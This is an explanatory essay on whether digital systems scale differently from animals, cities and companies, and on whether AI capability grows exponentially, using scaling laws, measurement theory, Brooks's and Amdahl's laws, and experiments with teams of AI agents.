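# Do digital systems scale differently from human and physical ones, and is AI progress exponential?

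## What it means to scale and to grow exponentially

Scaling is how a system's output or use of resources changes with its size. Biologists study how much more energy an animal burns when it is twice as heavy, economists how much more a city earns when it has twice the people, and computer scientists how much better a program performs on twice the hardware. Exponential growth is growth by a constant factor over equal periods, so the doubling time stays fixed. Good scaling does not imply exponential growth. A system can scale very well and hardly grow because nobody is making it bigger, and people can make even a badly scaling system grow exponentially if they keep multiplying what they put into it. People often overlook this distinction when they discuss artificial intelligence (AI). They argue that AI's abilities grow exponentially because software is easy to copy and can run on thousands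 of machines at once, and so escapes the limits on teams, cities and power plants.

An AI model is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers. Training sets those numbers by repeatedly running the model on text or practice problems and correcting it. Inference is using the finished model to answer a question or do a job. Both take compute, meaning arithmetic operations. A benchmark is a fixed set of test tasks with a scoring rule. An agent is a model that works through a task in many steps with tools such as a code editor.

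### The two claims

Few people dispute the weak form of the claim about scaling, which is that digital systems have some properties that human and physical systems lack, and that these properties relax some limits. The Google DeepMind report *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) lists six advantages that grow with more compute: faster input and output, faster internal processing, larger working memory, the ability to move between computers, lossless copying, and the sharing of experience between copies. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel applied some of these advantages to hiring in *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, a February 2026 interview with the head of the AI company Anthropic. He said that an employer who has vetted one model can hire any number of copies of it, and the copies can share what they know, whereas every human recruit is a new risk.

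The strong claim is that these advantages free digital systems from limits altogether, so that a system's output grows at least as fast as its size, however big it gets. Genewein and colleagues claim much less. They expect physics and the theory of computation to limit even a superintelligent system, and they allow that analog computation could in principle use less energy than digital. Patel argued that if AI is so easy to hire, slow adoption suggests that the models cannot yet do the work. Amodei disagreed, and attributed the delay to the customers. Large companies adopt even an easily installed coding tool many months later than individual developers do, because they have to go through legal review and set the tool up for everyone. If Amodei is right, the limits of human organisations still apply to AI when organisations use it.

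The claim about growth also has a weak and a strong form. The weak form is that some measured quantity, such as training compute or the length of task a model can finish, has grown by a roughly constant factor each year for several years. The strong form is that capability itself grows exponentially. Amodei wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, an essay of June 2026, that scaling laws (measured relations between compute and performance) predict an "exponential increase in general cognitive capabilities with increasing computing power". Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote in *Three Observations* in February 2025 that a model's intelligence roughly equals the logarithm of the resources used to train and run it. A logarithm is the inverse of an exponential, so the heads of two leading AI companies contradict each other if their statements are read literally.

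Others doubt that AI progress is exponential. In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) fitted an S-shaped curve to the best-known record of task lengths, maintained by the evaluation group METR, and found that the curve had passed its steepest point in June 2025. Their data ended with a model from November 2025, and they still called continued exponential improvement plausible. Axios' *AI industry's exponential faith throws a curve* (2025) argued that every real exponential has eventually flattened, and that AI's will too unless AI differs from all earlier inventions. Genewein and colleagues think exponential growth in compute could bring linear growth in capability, exponential growth, or anything in between.

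### Six curves and the log axis

Scaling is usually described by an exponent, the power b in the formula output = constant × size^b. When b is 1, scaling is linear, and doubling the size doubles the output. When b is 0.8, doubling the size multiplies output by only 1.74, which is sublinear scaling; when b is 1.2, the multiple is 2.30, which is superlinear. Time does not appear in the formula. Under Metcalfe's law, a network's value rises with the square of its number of users, so the law is a power law with an exponent of 2, although Axios counts it as an exponential principle.

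The table below shows the difference in numbers. Every curve starts at 1, and x can stand for years, units of compute or anything else that increases in equal steps.

| x | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear: x | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
| Logarithmic: 1 + log₂x | 1 | 2 | 2.6 | 3 | 3.3 | 3.6 | 3.8 | 4 |
| Power law: x² | 1 | 4 | 9 | 16 | 25 | 36 | 49 | 64 |
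| Exponential: 2^(x−1) | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 | 128 |
| Logistic, with a ceiling of 20 | 1 | 1.9 | 3.5 | 5.9 | 9.1 | 12.5 | 15.4 | 17.4 |
| Hyperbolic: 8/(9−x) | 1 | 1.1 | 1.3 | 1.6 | 2 | 2.7 | 4 | 8 |

The logarithmic curve gains 1 each time x doubles, so each further gain takes twice as large an increase in x as the last. The power law quadruples with each doubling of x. It stays ahead of the exponential up to x = 6, then falls behind permanently because the exponential doubles with every step. The logistic curve also nearly doubles with each step at first. At x = 3 it is at 3.5 and the exponential is at 4, a gap that ordinary noise in the data would hide. Its largest gain comes between x = 5 and x = 6, where it passes its inflection point at half the ceiling, and after that its gains shrink. The hyperbolic curve looks the least dramatic for most of the table, but it doubles in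 four steps, then two, then one, and at x = 9 it would be infinite.

Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, obtains most of these patterns from a single equation, dA/dt = kA^r, where the growth rate of a quantity A depends on how large A already is. Growth is linear when r = 0, quadratic when r = ½, exponential when r = 1, and hyperbolic when r is above 1. Subtracting kA²/K from the exponential case gives logistic growth. This term is negligible at first and halts growth when A reaches the ceiling K. Ord notes that the equation omits a narrow class of curves, such as dA/dt = A log A, where the doubling time keeps shrinking but A never becomes infinite in finite time. As far as Ord knows, no one in the field expects a real quantity to reach infinity. A hyperbola, like an exponential, can fit well over a long period and then stop fitting.

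Most charts of AI progress have a logarithmic axis, on which equal distances stand for equal factors, so that 1, 10 and 100 are evenly spaced. When the vertical axis is logarithmic and the horizontal axis shows time on an ordinary scale, exponential growth is a straight line, logistic growth flattens out and hyperbolic growth bends upward. If only the horizontal axis is logarithmic, a straight line means logarithmic returns. If both axes are logarithmic, it means a power law, and the slope is the exponent. Readers therefore need to know which axes are logarithmic before they can identify the type of growth from a straight line. Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox*, an essay by Ord, discusses a chart of a reasoning model's accuracy on a contest for elite high-school mathematicians, plotted against compute on a log axis. The line is straight, which means that each equal gain in accuracy needs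 several times more compute than the one before.

### From growth in compute to growth in capability

"AI capability grows exponentially" may mean exponentially in time or exponentially in compute. The second claim is much stronger, because it would mean that each added unit of compute multiplies capability by a fixed factor. Suppose that going from 1 unit to 2 doubled a model's capability, and that compute then grew 4.5-fold a year. After one year, at 4.5 units, capability would be 11 times its level at 1 unit. After two years, at about 20 units, it would be more than 600,000 times that level. The usual charts of performance against compute instead show gains that need ever larger additions of compute, and the open question is which kind of diminishing return applies.

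Growth in time is another matter, because compute has itself been growing exponentially. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in the field, found no robust reason to prefer a hyperbolic or broken trend to a simple exponential in the record of training compute at the frontier. Write compute at time t as

C(t) = C₀·e^(gt),

where C₀ is the starting amount and g the growth rate. For growth of 4.5 times a year, g is the natural logarithm of 4.5, about 1.50, and compute doubles every 5.5 months.

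Under logarithmic returns, performance is P = α + β·ln C, with α and β constants. Putting in the formula for C gives

P(t) = α + β·ln C₀ + βg·t,

which is a straight line in time with slope βg. The logarithm undoes the exponential exactly. Under power-law returns, P = k·C^a, and the same substitution gives

P(t) = k·C₀^a·e^(agt),

which is exponential growth at the rate a·g. The table works both through, taking as the logarithmic case a test on which every tenfold increase in compute adds 10 points.

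| Returns to compute | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 5 years | Pattern over time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (Compute itself) | ×4.5 | ×20 | ×1,845 | Exponential, doubling in 5.5 months |
| Logarithmic, 10 points per tenfold | +6.5 | +13 | +33 | Linear |
| Power law, a = 0.5 | ×2.1 | ×4.5 | ×43 | Exponential, doubling in 11 months |
| Power law, a = 0.1 | ×1.16 | ×1.35 | ×2.1 | Exponential, doubling in 4.6 years |

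The last row grows exponentially in the full mathematical sense, but only by 16% a year. In every row the pace depends on how fast compute grows. If g halves, the yearly gain in points halves and the doubling times double. If compute instead rises by a fixed amount each year, the straight line flattens into a logarithmic curve and the exponentials become powers of time.

Better algorithms raise g but don't change the argument. Genewein and colleagues multiply yearly gains in hardware (1.5 times), investment (2.5 times) and algorithmic efficiency (3 times) to get the growth in "effective compute", which they conservatively estimate at tenfold a year. At that rate, the score on the logarithmic test rises by 10 points a year instead of 6.5, which is still linear growth. The argument could fail if AI speeds up the research that makes compute more effective, because this feedback would make g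 rise with capability.

In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) applied the derivation in reverse to the time horizon, the length of task (in human working time) that a model completes with a stated probability. Both the time horizon and compute had grown exponentially since 2019. If the time horizon depends on effective compute, and if compute for experiments sets the pace of algorithmic progress, then the time horizon must follow a power law in compute, and halving the growth rate of compute would halve that of the time horizon. The second assumption rules out the feedback just described. The inference also calls for caution because any two quantities that grow exponentially over the same years will trace a power law when plotted against each other, whether or not one causes the other.

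Whitfill and colleagues therefore looked for evidence that did not depend on trends over calendar time. They took two families of models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, each containing models that share algorithms but differ in compute, and plotted the logarithm of time horizon against the logarithm of compute. A single slope fitted all 30 data points fairly well, with an R² of 0.91 (1 would be a perfect fit), though the trend levelled off for the largest models. They inferred most of the time horizons from benchmark scores and do not call the result decisive, but it makes power-law returns credible for this one measure.

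The derivation also narrows the gap between Amodei and Altman. Amodei told Patel that a model's results on mathematics contests and many other tasks are log-linear in the length of training, the same logarithmic relationship Altman describes. Such scores rise linearly over time while compute grows exponentially. *Three Observations* describes the socioeconomic value of linear gains in intelligence as "super-exponential", but offers no measurement of that value.

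### Which numbers can double

All of this assumes that capability is a quantity that can double. Perrier (2025), in *Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence*, sorts AI measurements by the classical types of scale, which differ in how the numbers can be changed without losing information. On an ordinal scale, such as leaderboard rank, only the order matters, so the numbers can be changed in any way that preserves it. An interval scale, such as degrees Celsius, has equal steps but an arbitrary zero, so all values can be multiplied by a positive constant and shifted by another constant. A ratio scale, such as training time or energy use, has a true zero, so only the unit can be changed.

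Exponential growth means growth by a constant ratio, and ratios are meaningful only on a ratio scale, which has a true zero. Suppose a score runs 10, 20, 40, 80 in successive years. On an interval scale the zero is arbitrary, so we can add 100 to every value without changing the information. The scores become 110, 120, 140, 180, and they now grow by 9%, 17% and 29% instead of doubling each year. An ordinal scale records only order, so 1, 2, 3, 4 and 2, 4, 8, 16 are the same data, and any steadily rising record can be presented as exponential.

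General capability scores for AI are interval scales at best. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) estimates a model's capability C and a benchmark's difficulty D together, using the formula score = σ(α(C − D)), where σ is an S-shaped function that keeps the score between 0% and 100% and α is each benchmark's slope. Because the formula depends only on the difference C − D, adding 50 to every capability and every difficulty leaves all predicted scores unchanged. The data therefore do not determine a zero point, and "twice as capable" has no meaning on such a scale.

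One can construct a ratio scale from it, because the odds of success in this formula are e^(α(C − D)), so equal steps in C multiply the odds by equal factors. Ord gives the example of chess, where Elo ratings are a logarithmic scale. A player who gains 400 points every few years improves linearly in Elo, but their odds of beating a fixed opponent grow exponentially, by a factor of ten each time. We cannot tell from game records whether the rating or the odds is the real measure of skill. *Artificiality's First Exam* (2026) reports the same dispute among psychometricians. Some hold that ratios of odds are meaningful, while others reply that any order-preserving transformation of a fitted ability score gives an equally valid model.

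Percentage scores have a true zero, but they cannot keep growing exponentially because they stop at 100. *Large language models are not improving exponentially*, a 2026 reply to the management professor Ethan Mollick, examines an exponential curve he fitted to scores on GDPval, a benchmark that compares models with human experts. The curve doubled every 237 days and stood at 87% on 5 March, so it would pass 100% around 21 April. A logistic curve stays below 100%, but it levels off because of the test's upper limit as much as because of the models, and a harder test would start the curve again.

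Compute, cost and hours of work have true zeros and no built-in ceiling, so whether they grow exponentially is a factual question. The same is true of the time horizon, which is measured in hours. If it goes from one hour to two, it has doubled, whatever one's view of intelligence. But calling the model twice as capable assumes that capability is proportional to hours. Someone who measured capability by the logarithm of hours would see the same record as linear progress.

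## How animals, cities and companies scale

Biologists have studied how animals scale for more than 150 years. In the 2000s, the physicist Geoffrey West and his colleagues began applying the same methods to cities, and then to companies.

### Animals and Kleiber's law

In 1932 Max Kleiber reported that the metabolic rate of mammals, the energy they burn per unit of time at rest, rises as body mass to the power 3/4. *Why Cities Keep Growing, Corporations and People Always Die* (West, 2011) gives the example of an animal that has 10,000 times as many cells as another but needs only 1,000 times as much energy. Each doubling of mass lowers energy use per gram by about 16%. According to *Sizing Up Allometric Scaling Theory*, heart rate falls as mass to the power −1/4 and lifespan rises roughly as mass to the power 1/4, so the larger animal in West's example has a heart that beats a tenth as fast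 and lives about ten times as long.

From 1997 on, West and the biologists James Brown and Brian Enquist published a model that derives the 3/4 exponent from the geometry of blood vessels and other branching networks. They assumed that the network reaches every part of the body, that its smallest tubes are the same size in all species, and that evolution has minimised the energy needed to pump fluid through it. Each capillary then delivers the same flow, so metabolic rate is proportional to the number of capillaries, n. In the simplest version, the tubes leaving a junction have the same total cross-section as the tube entering it. The total cross-section is therefore the same at every level, from the aorta to the capillaries, and is proportional to n. To reach every part of a larger body, the longest tubes must lengthen as n^(1/3). Blood volume is roughly cross-section times length, so it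 grows as n × n^(1/3) = n^(4/3). Blood volume is also proportional to body mass M, so M ∝ n^(4/3), and n and metabolic rate are both proportional to M^(3/4).

In West's example, an animal with 1,000 times as many capillaries needs vessels 10 times as long, and therefore 10,000 times as much blood and body mass. The larger animal has fewer capillaries per gram of tissue because a larger share of its blood is in transit.

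Biologists still argue about the exponent. *Metabolic scaling* describes some agreement since the 1960s that a consistent relationship exists, at least among warm-blooded animals, but widespread scepticism that it holds for all life. *Mass, phylogeny, and temperature are sufficient to explain differences in metabolic scaling* lists studies that support 2/3, studies that support 3/4, and studies that find different exponents in different groups of animals. For mammals as a whole, both favoured values are well below 1, so energy use scales sublinearly with either one.

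### Cities

West's group then asked whether a large city is a scaled-up small one, as a whale is roughly a scaled-up mouse. In *Growth, innovation, scaling, and the pace of life in cities*, Bettencourt, Lobo and colleagues (2007) collected data mostly from the United States, with some from Europe and China. Where they could, they defined a city as a labour market, an urban core plus the surrounding districts from which many people commute to it. They estimated each quantity's scaling exponent by fitting a straight line to the logarithms of the cities' totals and populations. The last column of the table converts some of these exponents into the change per head when population doubles.

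| Quantity | Country and year | Cities | Exponent | Change per head |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New patents | US, 2001 | 331 | 1.27 | +21% |
| Serious crimes | US, 2003 | 287 | 1.16 | +12% |
| Total wages | US, 2002 | 361 | 1.12 | +9% |
| Housing | US, 1990 | 316 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Household electricity use | Germany, 2002 | 377 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Length of electrical cables | Germany, 2002 | 380 | 0.87 | −9% |
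| Road surface | Germany, 2002 | 29 | 0.83 | −11% |
| Petrol stations | US, 2001 | 318 | 0.77 | −15% |

Things that people need individually, such as housing, scale linearly with a city's population. Infrastructure scales sublinearly, as metabolism does in animals. Wages, patents and crime scale superlinearly, which has no counterpart in the biology. With rounded exponents of 1.15 for social output and 0.85 for infrastructure, a city twice as large has 2^1.15 = 2.22 times the output and 2^0.85 = 1.80 times the infrastructure, so output per person is 11% higher and infrastructure per person is 10% lower.

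Bettencourt and Lobo (2016), in *Urban scaling in Europe*, summarise a theory that links the two effects. People benefit from meeting each other, and travel costs limit how far a city can spread. In equilibrium, the theory predicts that built area grows as population to the power 5/6. Density then rises as population to the power 1/6, and so does the number of contacts each person has. If output depends on contacts, total output grows as population to the power 7/6, or about 1.17. Bettencourt and Lobo compare this to Metcalfe's law, whose exponent of 2 assumes that everyone can connect to everyone. The exponent for cities is much smaller because people have to travel and have limited time and energy.

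The 2007 paper also derived a theory of growth. Suppose that a city of N people produces resources Y₀N^b, that each person's upkeep takes R per unit of time, and that adding a person takes E. Whatever is left after upkeep goes into growth:

dN/dt = (Y₀/E)·N^b − (R/E)·N.

If b is below 1, upkeep eventually catches up with income and growth stops. Mammals reach a stable adult size because their upkeep grows in proportion to mass, while their energy supply grows only as mass to the power 3/4. If b is exactly 1, growth is exponential. If b is above 1 and the city can initially cover its upkeep, the surplus per head keeps rising and growth becomes hyperbolic, which means the population would become infinite in a finite time.

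Real cities run out of resources before that. Bettencourt and colleagues argue that a city then stagnates and collapses unless a major innovation changes the constants and starts a new cycle. The time available before each crisis shrinks as N^(1−b), so at b = 1.15 each doubling of population shortens it by 10%. They estimate this time at roughly 50 years for a city of one million, which would make it about 37 years for a city of eight million. Their evidence is New York's population record, in which they find successively shorter periods of accelerating growth, separated by brief slowdowns. One city's history is weak evidence for a general law, and the derivation also assumes that an exponent from a comparison of many cities describes how a single city develops.

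### Testing the urban exponents

In *Constructing cities, deconstructing scaling laws* (2013), Arcaute and colleagues tested how much the exponents depend on where a city's boundary is drawn. They defined cities in England and Wales as groups of small census districts, of which there were 8,850. They joined neighbouring districts above a chosen population density, then added districts from which more than a chosen share of commuters travelled to the city. By varying these thresholds and the minimum size of a city, they produced over 20,000 versions of the urban map.

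Most quantities scaled about linearly under every definition of a city that Arcaute and colleagues tried, including total income, which was expected to be superlinear. Patents were superlinear when the minimum city size was 10,000 people, but with a minimum of 50,000, they could not rule out a linear relationship. Some places with more than 180,000 people had no patents in ten years, while Cambridge had far more than its size would predict. *Paradoxical Interpretations of Urban Scaling Laws* (2015) found that in France, too, some quantities changed scaling regime when researchers switched between two official definitions of a city.

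The measured exponent also depends on the statistical method. A line fitted to logarithms gives a village the same weight as a metropolis, although half of Brazil's population lives in the 201 largest of its 5,565 municipalities. *Is this scaling nonlinear?* (Leitão, Miotto and colleagues, 2016) applied five statistical models to 15 datasets. The models made different assumptions about how widely cities scatter around the average, and some gave large cities more weight. Four datasets came out linear, four superlinear and three sublinear, and four were inconclusive. For cinema attendance in European cities, the usual method gave an exponent of 1.46, and a model with more flexible scatter gave 1.00. None of the five models described the data adequately in 12 of the 15 datasets, so the comparison shows only which model fitted those datasets least badly. Two of the original findings held under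 every model. The economic output of American cities was superlinear, with exponents from 1.11 to 1.14, and the length of their roads was sublinear, at 0.81 to 0.85.

Bettencourt and Lobo replied that their theory applies only to cities defined as integrated labour markets, and that other boundaries should give inconsistent results. They used newly harmonised definitions of this kind for 102 cities in 12 European countries, and removed national differences in wealth by measuring each city against its country's average. Economic output scaled with an exponent of 1.17 (95% confidence interval 1.11 to 1.22), almost exactly as predicted. Urbanised area scaled sublinearly, with an exponent of 0.93, but this was clearly above the predicted 5/6 (about 0.83). The interval for patents, 0.91 to 1.34, was too wide to show whether they scale superlinearly or sublinearly.

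This is a good answer on economic output for Europe as a whole, but a weaker one for Britain, where the exponent was 1.12, based on only 15 cities, with an interval that reached down to 1.00. Arcaute and colleagues had also tried commuting-based boundaries, including the customary 30% threshold, and found that income still scaled almost linearly with population.

A more basic objection is that an exponent found by comparing cities may not describe how any one city grows. Suppose that one city has a million people on 200 square kilometres and another has four million on 400. Comparing them gives an exponent of 0.5. Yet each city may add land in proportion to its population, so that the smaller one would cover 400 square kilometres with only two million people. Marquis and Barthelemy (2026), in *Urban scaling and the dynamics of individual cities*, found this pattern in real data. Across 19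 cities, built area scaled with an exponent of 0.5 to 0.7, but the area of individual cities grew roughly linearly with population, though in some cities the slope changed over time.

The gap is even larger for wages. Across 363 American metropolitan areas, the exponent was 1.13 in 2006 and similar throughout the period from 1969 to 2015. Within individual cities over time, it averaged 4 to 5. Wages rise for many reasons besides city size, and the exponent over time includes their effects. If a city's population grows by 1% a year while its total wages grow by 5%, the exponent is about 5 whatever the cause, so it doesn't show that doubling a city's population would multiply its wages at least sixteenfold. The 1.13 isn't a forecast for a growing city either. Marquis and Barthelemy accept such forecasts only where large systems are scaled-up versions of small ones, as with Kleiber's law. They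 conclude that planners should not use exponents from comparisons of cities to predict how one city will change.

If they are right, the growth equation may still be sound, but 1.15 is the wrong number to use in it. Other recent work also counts against a fixed law. *Evolving spatiotemporal patterns and urban scaling of deaths from external causes* (2026) followed Brazilian cities from 1996 to 2023 and found that the exponent for suicides rose slowly, whereas Bettencourt and Lobo assume that exponents stay constant. The growth equation also implies that larger cities grow faster in percentage terms than smaller ones in the same country. *Large cities lose their growth advantage as countries urbanize* (2025) concludes that this advantage disappears as countries develop.

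### Companies

West had thought companies might scale like cities, but in 2011 he reported that they scale sublinearly, like animals. He blamed bureaucracy. In his account, a young company tolerates eccentric people and tries many things, but this begins to fade at around 50 to 100 employees, as the administration every company needs comes to dominate innovation. Companies fire mavericks and cut research when business is bad, whereas cities keep adding new kinds of jobs and tolerate almost anyone. West called this interpretation speculative in the same conversation, in a passage quoted in Wei's *Cities are superlinear, companies are not*.

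Zhang, Kempes, West and colleagues published the detailed evidence in *Scaling laws and a general theory for the growth of public companies* (2021). They analysed 31,553 companies on American stock markets between 1950 and 2018 and 3,160 Chinese companies between 1996 and 2020. Using assets as the measure of size, they found that net income scaled with an exponent of about 0.85 in the United States and 0.83 in China, so a company with twice the assets earns about 10% less per dollar of assets. Sales also rose less than proportionally with assets.

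Companies grow by keeping profits and by borrowing. American companies' debts are on average proportional to their assets, so growth follows income:

dA/dt ∝ A^0.85.

This is the equation dA/dt = kA^r from the previous section with r = 0.85, just below the r = 1 that gives exponential growth. Its solution is a power of time, A ∝ t^6.7, and a correction for smaller companies lowers the exponent to 5.8, which matches the data. Unlike a mammal, a company on this curve never reaches a maximum size, but its doubling time keeps lengthening, from about 1.3 years at age 10 to 6.3 years at age 50.

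Marquis and Barthelemy's objection about cities applies less to these results, because Zhang and colleagues checked their equation against the histories of individual companies. Most followed it fairly well, though Apple grew much faster. The main analysis covers only public companies with positive income, so it describes the relatively successful ones. It also doesn't test West's explanation. Zhang and colleagues say that nobody has yet derived the exponent, and that the cause may be companies' internal structure, or competition and market size. They also say that the stock market grows exponentially although the average company doesn't, probably because new companies keep replacing old ones.

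### The contrast with digital systems

Cities produce more per person as they grow, at least in the comparisons where the evidence is strongest. They are therefore a counterexample to the simplest version of the first claim, that human systems become less productive as they grow and digital systems do not. At an exponent of 1.15, a city with ten times the population produces 41% more per person. A thousand copies of a program working on separate jobs produce a thousand times the output of one copy, which is an exponent of 1. The copies would have to make one another more productive to scale as well as a city.

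The difference is more likely to lie in E, the growth equation's term for the resources needed to add a unit. Bettencourt and colleagues interpret E/R as the time a person needs to reach productive maturity, and put it at around 20 years. Even with an exponent of only 1, a system that can add productive members much faster could outgrow any city, provided that it had the resources to maintain them.

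Nobody has established why companies scale sublinearly. If the cause is bureaucracy and the effort of coordinating employees, replacing employees with software might remove the limit, but if it is competition or the size of the market, a company staffed entirely by AI would face the same limit.

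## Teams of people and teams of AI agents

If the effort of coordinating employees makes large companies less productive, adding workers to a single project should have a similar effect. Software engineers have studied this for fifty years, and researchers now run similar comparisons with teams of AI agents.

### Brooks's law

In the 1960s Fred Brooks managed the development of OS/360, an operating system for IBM's mainframe computers. When the project fell behind schedule he added programmers, and he later concluded that this had delayed it further. His 1975 book *The Mythical Man-Month* drew from this experience a rule now known as Brooks's law: "Adding manpower to a late software project makes it later." He called the rule an outrageous oversimplification, but his reasons for it are easy to quantify.

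New people have to learn the project, and teaching them takes time from the people already working on it. Suppose four programmers have 24 person-weeks of work left, so they need six more weeks. Their manager adds two people, whose training takes four weeks and occupies one experienced programmer full time. In those four weeks the other three do 12 person-weeks of work, and then the full team of six does the remaining 12 in two weeks. The project still takes six weeks, and any time spent dividing up the work again makes it later.

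Some tasks can't be divided among workers. Brooks's example was pregnancy, which takes nine months no matter how many women are assigned to it. Other tasks can be divided only if the workers keep talking to each other. If everyone on a team of n people has to coordinate with everyone else, n(n−1)/2 pairs must coordinate, which is 10 pairs for 5 people and 1,225 for 50. This is an upper limit, because most organisations reduce the number of pairs that must coordinate by having people report to a manager or work to an agreed specification.

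Most recent tests of the law use records from GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, and their results disagree. *Aristotle vs. Ringelmann* (2016) argues that open-source projects scale superlinearly. Ringelmann was a French engineer who found that people pull less hard on a rope when more of them are pulling. The projects in the paper's sample were chosen at random, so most were small. An earlier study with a different result had used 58 of the 100 most popular projects on GitHub, each with more than 50 active developers. Size may explain part of the disagreement. *Revisiting Aristotle vs. Ringelmann* (2024) reports that projects with fewer than 20 contributors also scaled superlinearly, but less so once a team had more than 10 members.

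In *Big Data = Big Insights?*, Gote (2022) assembled what was then the largest curated collection of GitHub projects to explain why studies with similar data and methods reach opposite conclusions. According to the summary in *Oops!... I did it again* (2025), individual productivity fell as teams grew, on every measure and in both linear and quadratic models.

This is good evidence for diminishing returns, but Brooks's law is a stronger claim. A scaling exponent below 1 means that productivity per person falls as teams grow, but total output falls only if the exponent is negative. Comparing large and small teams also can't show what happens when a manager adds people to a late team, for the same reason that comparing cities can't show how one city will grow.

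### Amdahl's law

Brooks's point about indivisible tasks has an exact form, which goes back to a 1967 argument by the computer architect Gene Amdahl about machines with several processors. Let p be the share of a job that divides evenly among n workers, and suppose that the rest has to happen one step after another. The job then speeds up by a factor of

S(n) = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/n).

If a job would take one worker 100 hours, and 90 of those hours of work can be split among several people, a hundred workers can do the divisible part in 0.9 hours. The other 10 hours of work take as long as before, so the whole job takes 10.9 hours, and a hundred workers are only 9.2 times as fast as one. No number of workers can finish in less than 10 hours, so the speed-up never exceeds 10.

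| Share of the work that divides | 10 workers | 100 workers | 1,000 workers | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 9.9 | 10 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 50 | 91 | 100 |

The formula is the same whether the workers are people, processors or AI agents. It is optimistic because it assumes that coordination takes no time. Suppose each worker adds six minutes of coordination to the 100-hour job. The total time in hours for n workers is then 10 + 90/n + 0.1n, which is shortest with 30 workers, at 16 hours. Each worker beyond 30 makes the job take longer, even if nobody needs training, and with 100 workers it takes 20.9 hours.

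Amdahl's law limits how soon a group can finish one job, but not how much work it can do on separate jobs. If 10 hours of a 100-hour job can't be divided, adding workers shortens only the other 90, while using faster workers shortens both parts. This favours software, since the same model can often run faster on better hardware.

### An experiment with agent teams

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared single agents with teams on six benchmarks. They tested 260 combinations of model, benchmark and type of team, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. In an "independent" team, the agents worked separately and a final step joined their answers without comparing them. In a "centralised" team, a coordinating agent handed out subtasks and checked the results. In a "decentralised" team, the agents debated, and a "hybrid" team combined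 a coordinator with some direct discussion between agents. The single agents and the teams had the same tools and instructions and roughly the same total computation, so each member of a team could use less computation than an agent working alone.

The table gives the single agent's average success rate and the relative change when a team did the same tasks. On the finance benchmark, for example, a centralised team raised the success rate from 35% to 63%, a gain of 81%.

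| Benchmark | Single agent | Independent team | Centralised team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance Agent (analysing companies) | 35% | +57% | +81% |
| BrowseComp-Plus (finding information on websites) | 32% | −35% | 0% |
| Terminal-Bench (command-line tasks) | 34% | +2% | −19% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software faults) | 52% | −15% | −3% |
| PlanCraft (making objects in the game Minecraft) | 57% | −70% | −50% |
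| WorkBench (office tasks) | 63% | −11% | −1% |

Across all benchmarks and types of team, the average change was −0.3%. The structure of the tasks caused the large gains and losses. In the finance tasks, one agent could read regulatory news while another read company filings and a third assessed the effect on operations, and the coordinator combined what they found. In PlanCraft, each step depends on the one before. To make a stone wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the stone into place and crafted the wall. A centralised team gave the recipe to one agent, the inventory to another and the crafting to a third, although only the third had useful work to do. The messages between them took up computation that the single agent would have used on the problem.

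The equal budgets make this a fair test of whether to divide a fixed amount of computation among several agents. Brooks faced a different decision, because each programmer he added increased the hours available for the work. A company that adds agents usually pays for extra computation too, so the losses in the table probably overstate what it would lose by enlarging a team.

Kim and colleagues also report that teams stop helping once a single agent succeeds on more than about 45% of tasks. Four of the six benchmarks fit this pattern reasonably well, but on Terminal-Bench the centralised team did much worse than the single agent, which scored well below 45%. The effect in their statistical model is also no longer statistically significant after they allow for having only six benchmarks. The threshold is a plausible rule of thumb, and it makes sense that a team has less to add when one agent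 already does well.

Teams failed about 1.1 to 1.3 times as often as single agents. The much larger figures reported for error growth, 17.2-fold in independent teams and 4.4-fold in centralised ones, are estimates, based on the text the agents produced, of how much extra work their failures to coordinate caused. The failure rate could not have risen anywhere near 17-fold, because single agents already failed on about half the tasks. Teams whose members or coordinator checked each other's work made 23% fewer factual errors than a single agent, while independent teams made 5% more. But hybrid teams, which had the most complicated rules, introduced new errors in 12% of cases, such as misread messages and conflicts over who should do what.

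Discussion grew faster than team size. Kim and colleagues fitted the total number of turns, in which an agent reasons and responds, as 2.72 × (n + 0.5)^1.724 for a team of n agents. Doubling a team from five to ten would roughly triple the turns, somewhat less than the growth in Brooks's count of pairs. In a smaller test with up to nine agents, teams using Gemini 2.0 Flash did best with seven. Decentralised teams using the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro did best with fewer.

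The strongest models in the study, such as GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, are now well behind the frontier, so the percentages are probably out of date. A stronger model might coordinate better, but it might also need less help from other agents. The more recent *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) also finds a limit in teams that build web applications. The number of tokens (the pieces of text that models read and write) used per agent fell until a team had about eight agents. It then rose, so total token use grew faster than the number of agents. This result is about cost, and a company might still pay more to finish sooner.

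### Sixteen agents and a compiler

*Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, which Anthropic published in February 2026, describes a much larger project. Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, set 16 agents running the company's model Claude Opus 4.6 to write a compiler from scratch, without internet access. A compiler translates code into instructions that a processor can run. Over two weeks and nearly 2,000 sessions, the agents produced 100,000 lines of code for just under $20,000, or about 20 cents a line. The compiler could build a working version of Linux for three families of processors, and it passed 99% of the tests in most standard test suites.

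The agents had no manager and sent each other no messages. Each agent worked on its own copy of the code. It claimed a task by writing a small file to a shared folder, merged its finished changes with everyone else's, and then deleted the file. Sixteen workers form 120 pairs, but each agent needed only one connection, to the shared files. The agents' changes often conflicted, and they usually resolved the conflicts themselves.

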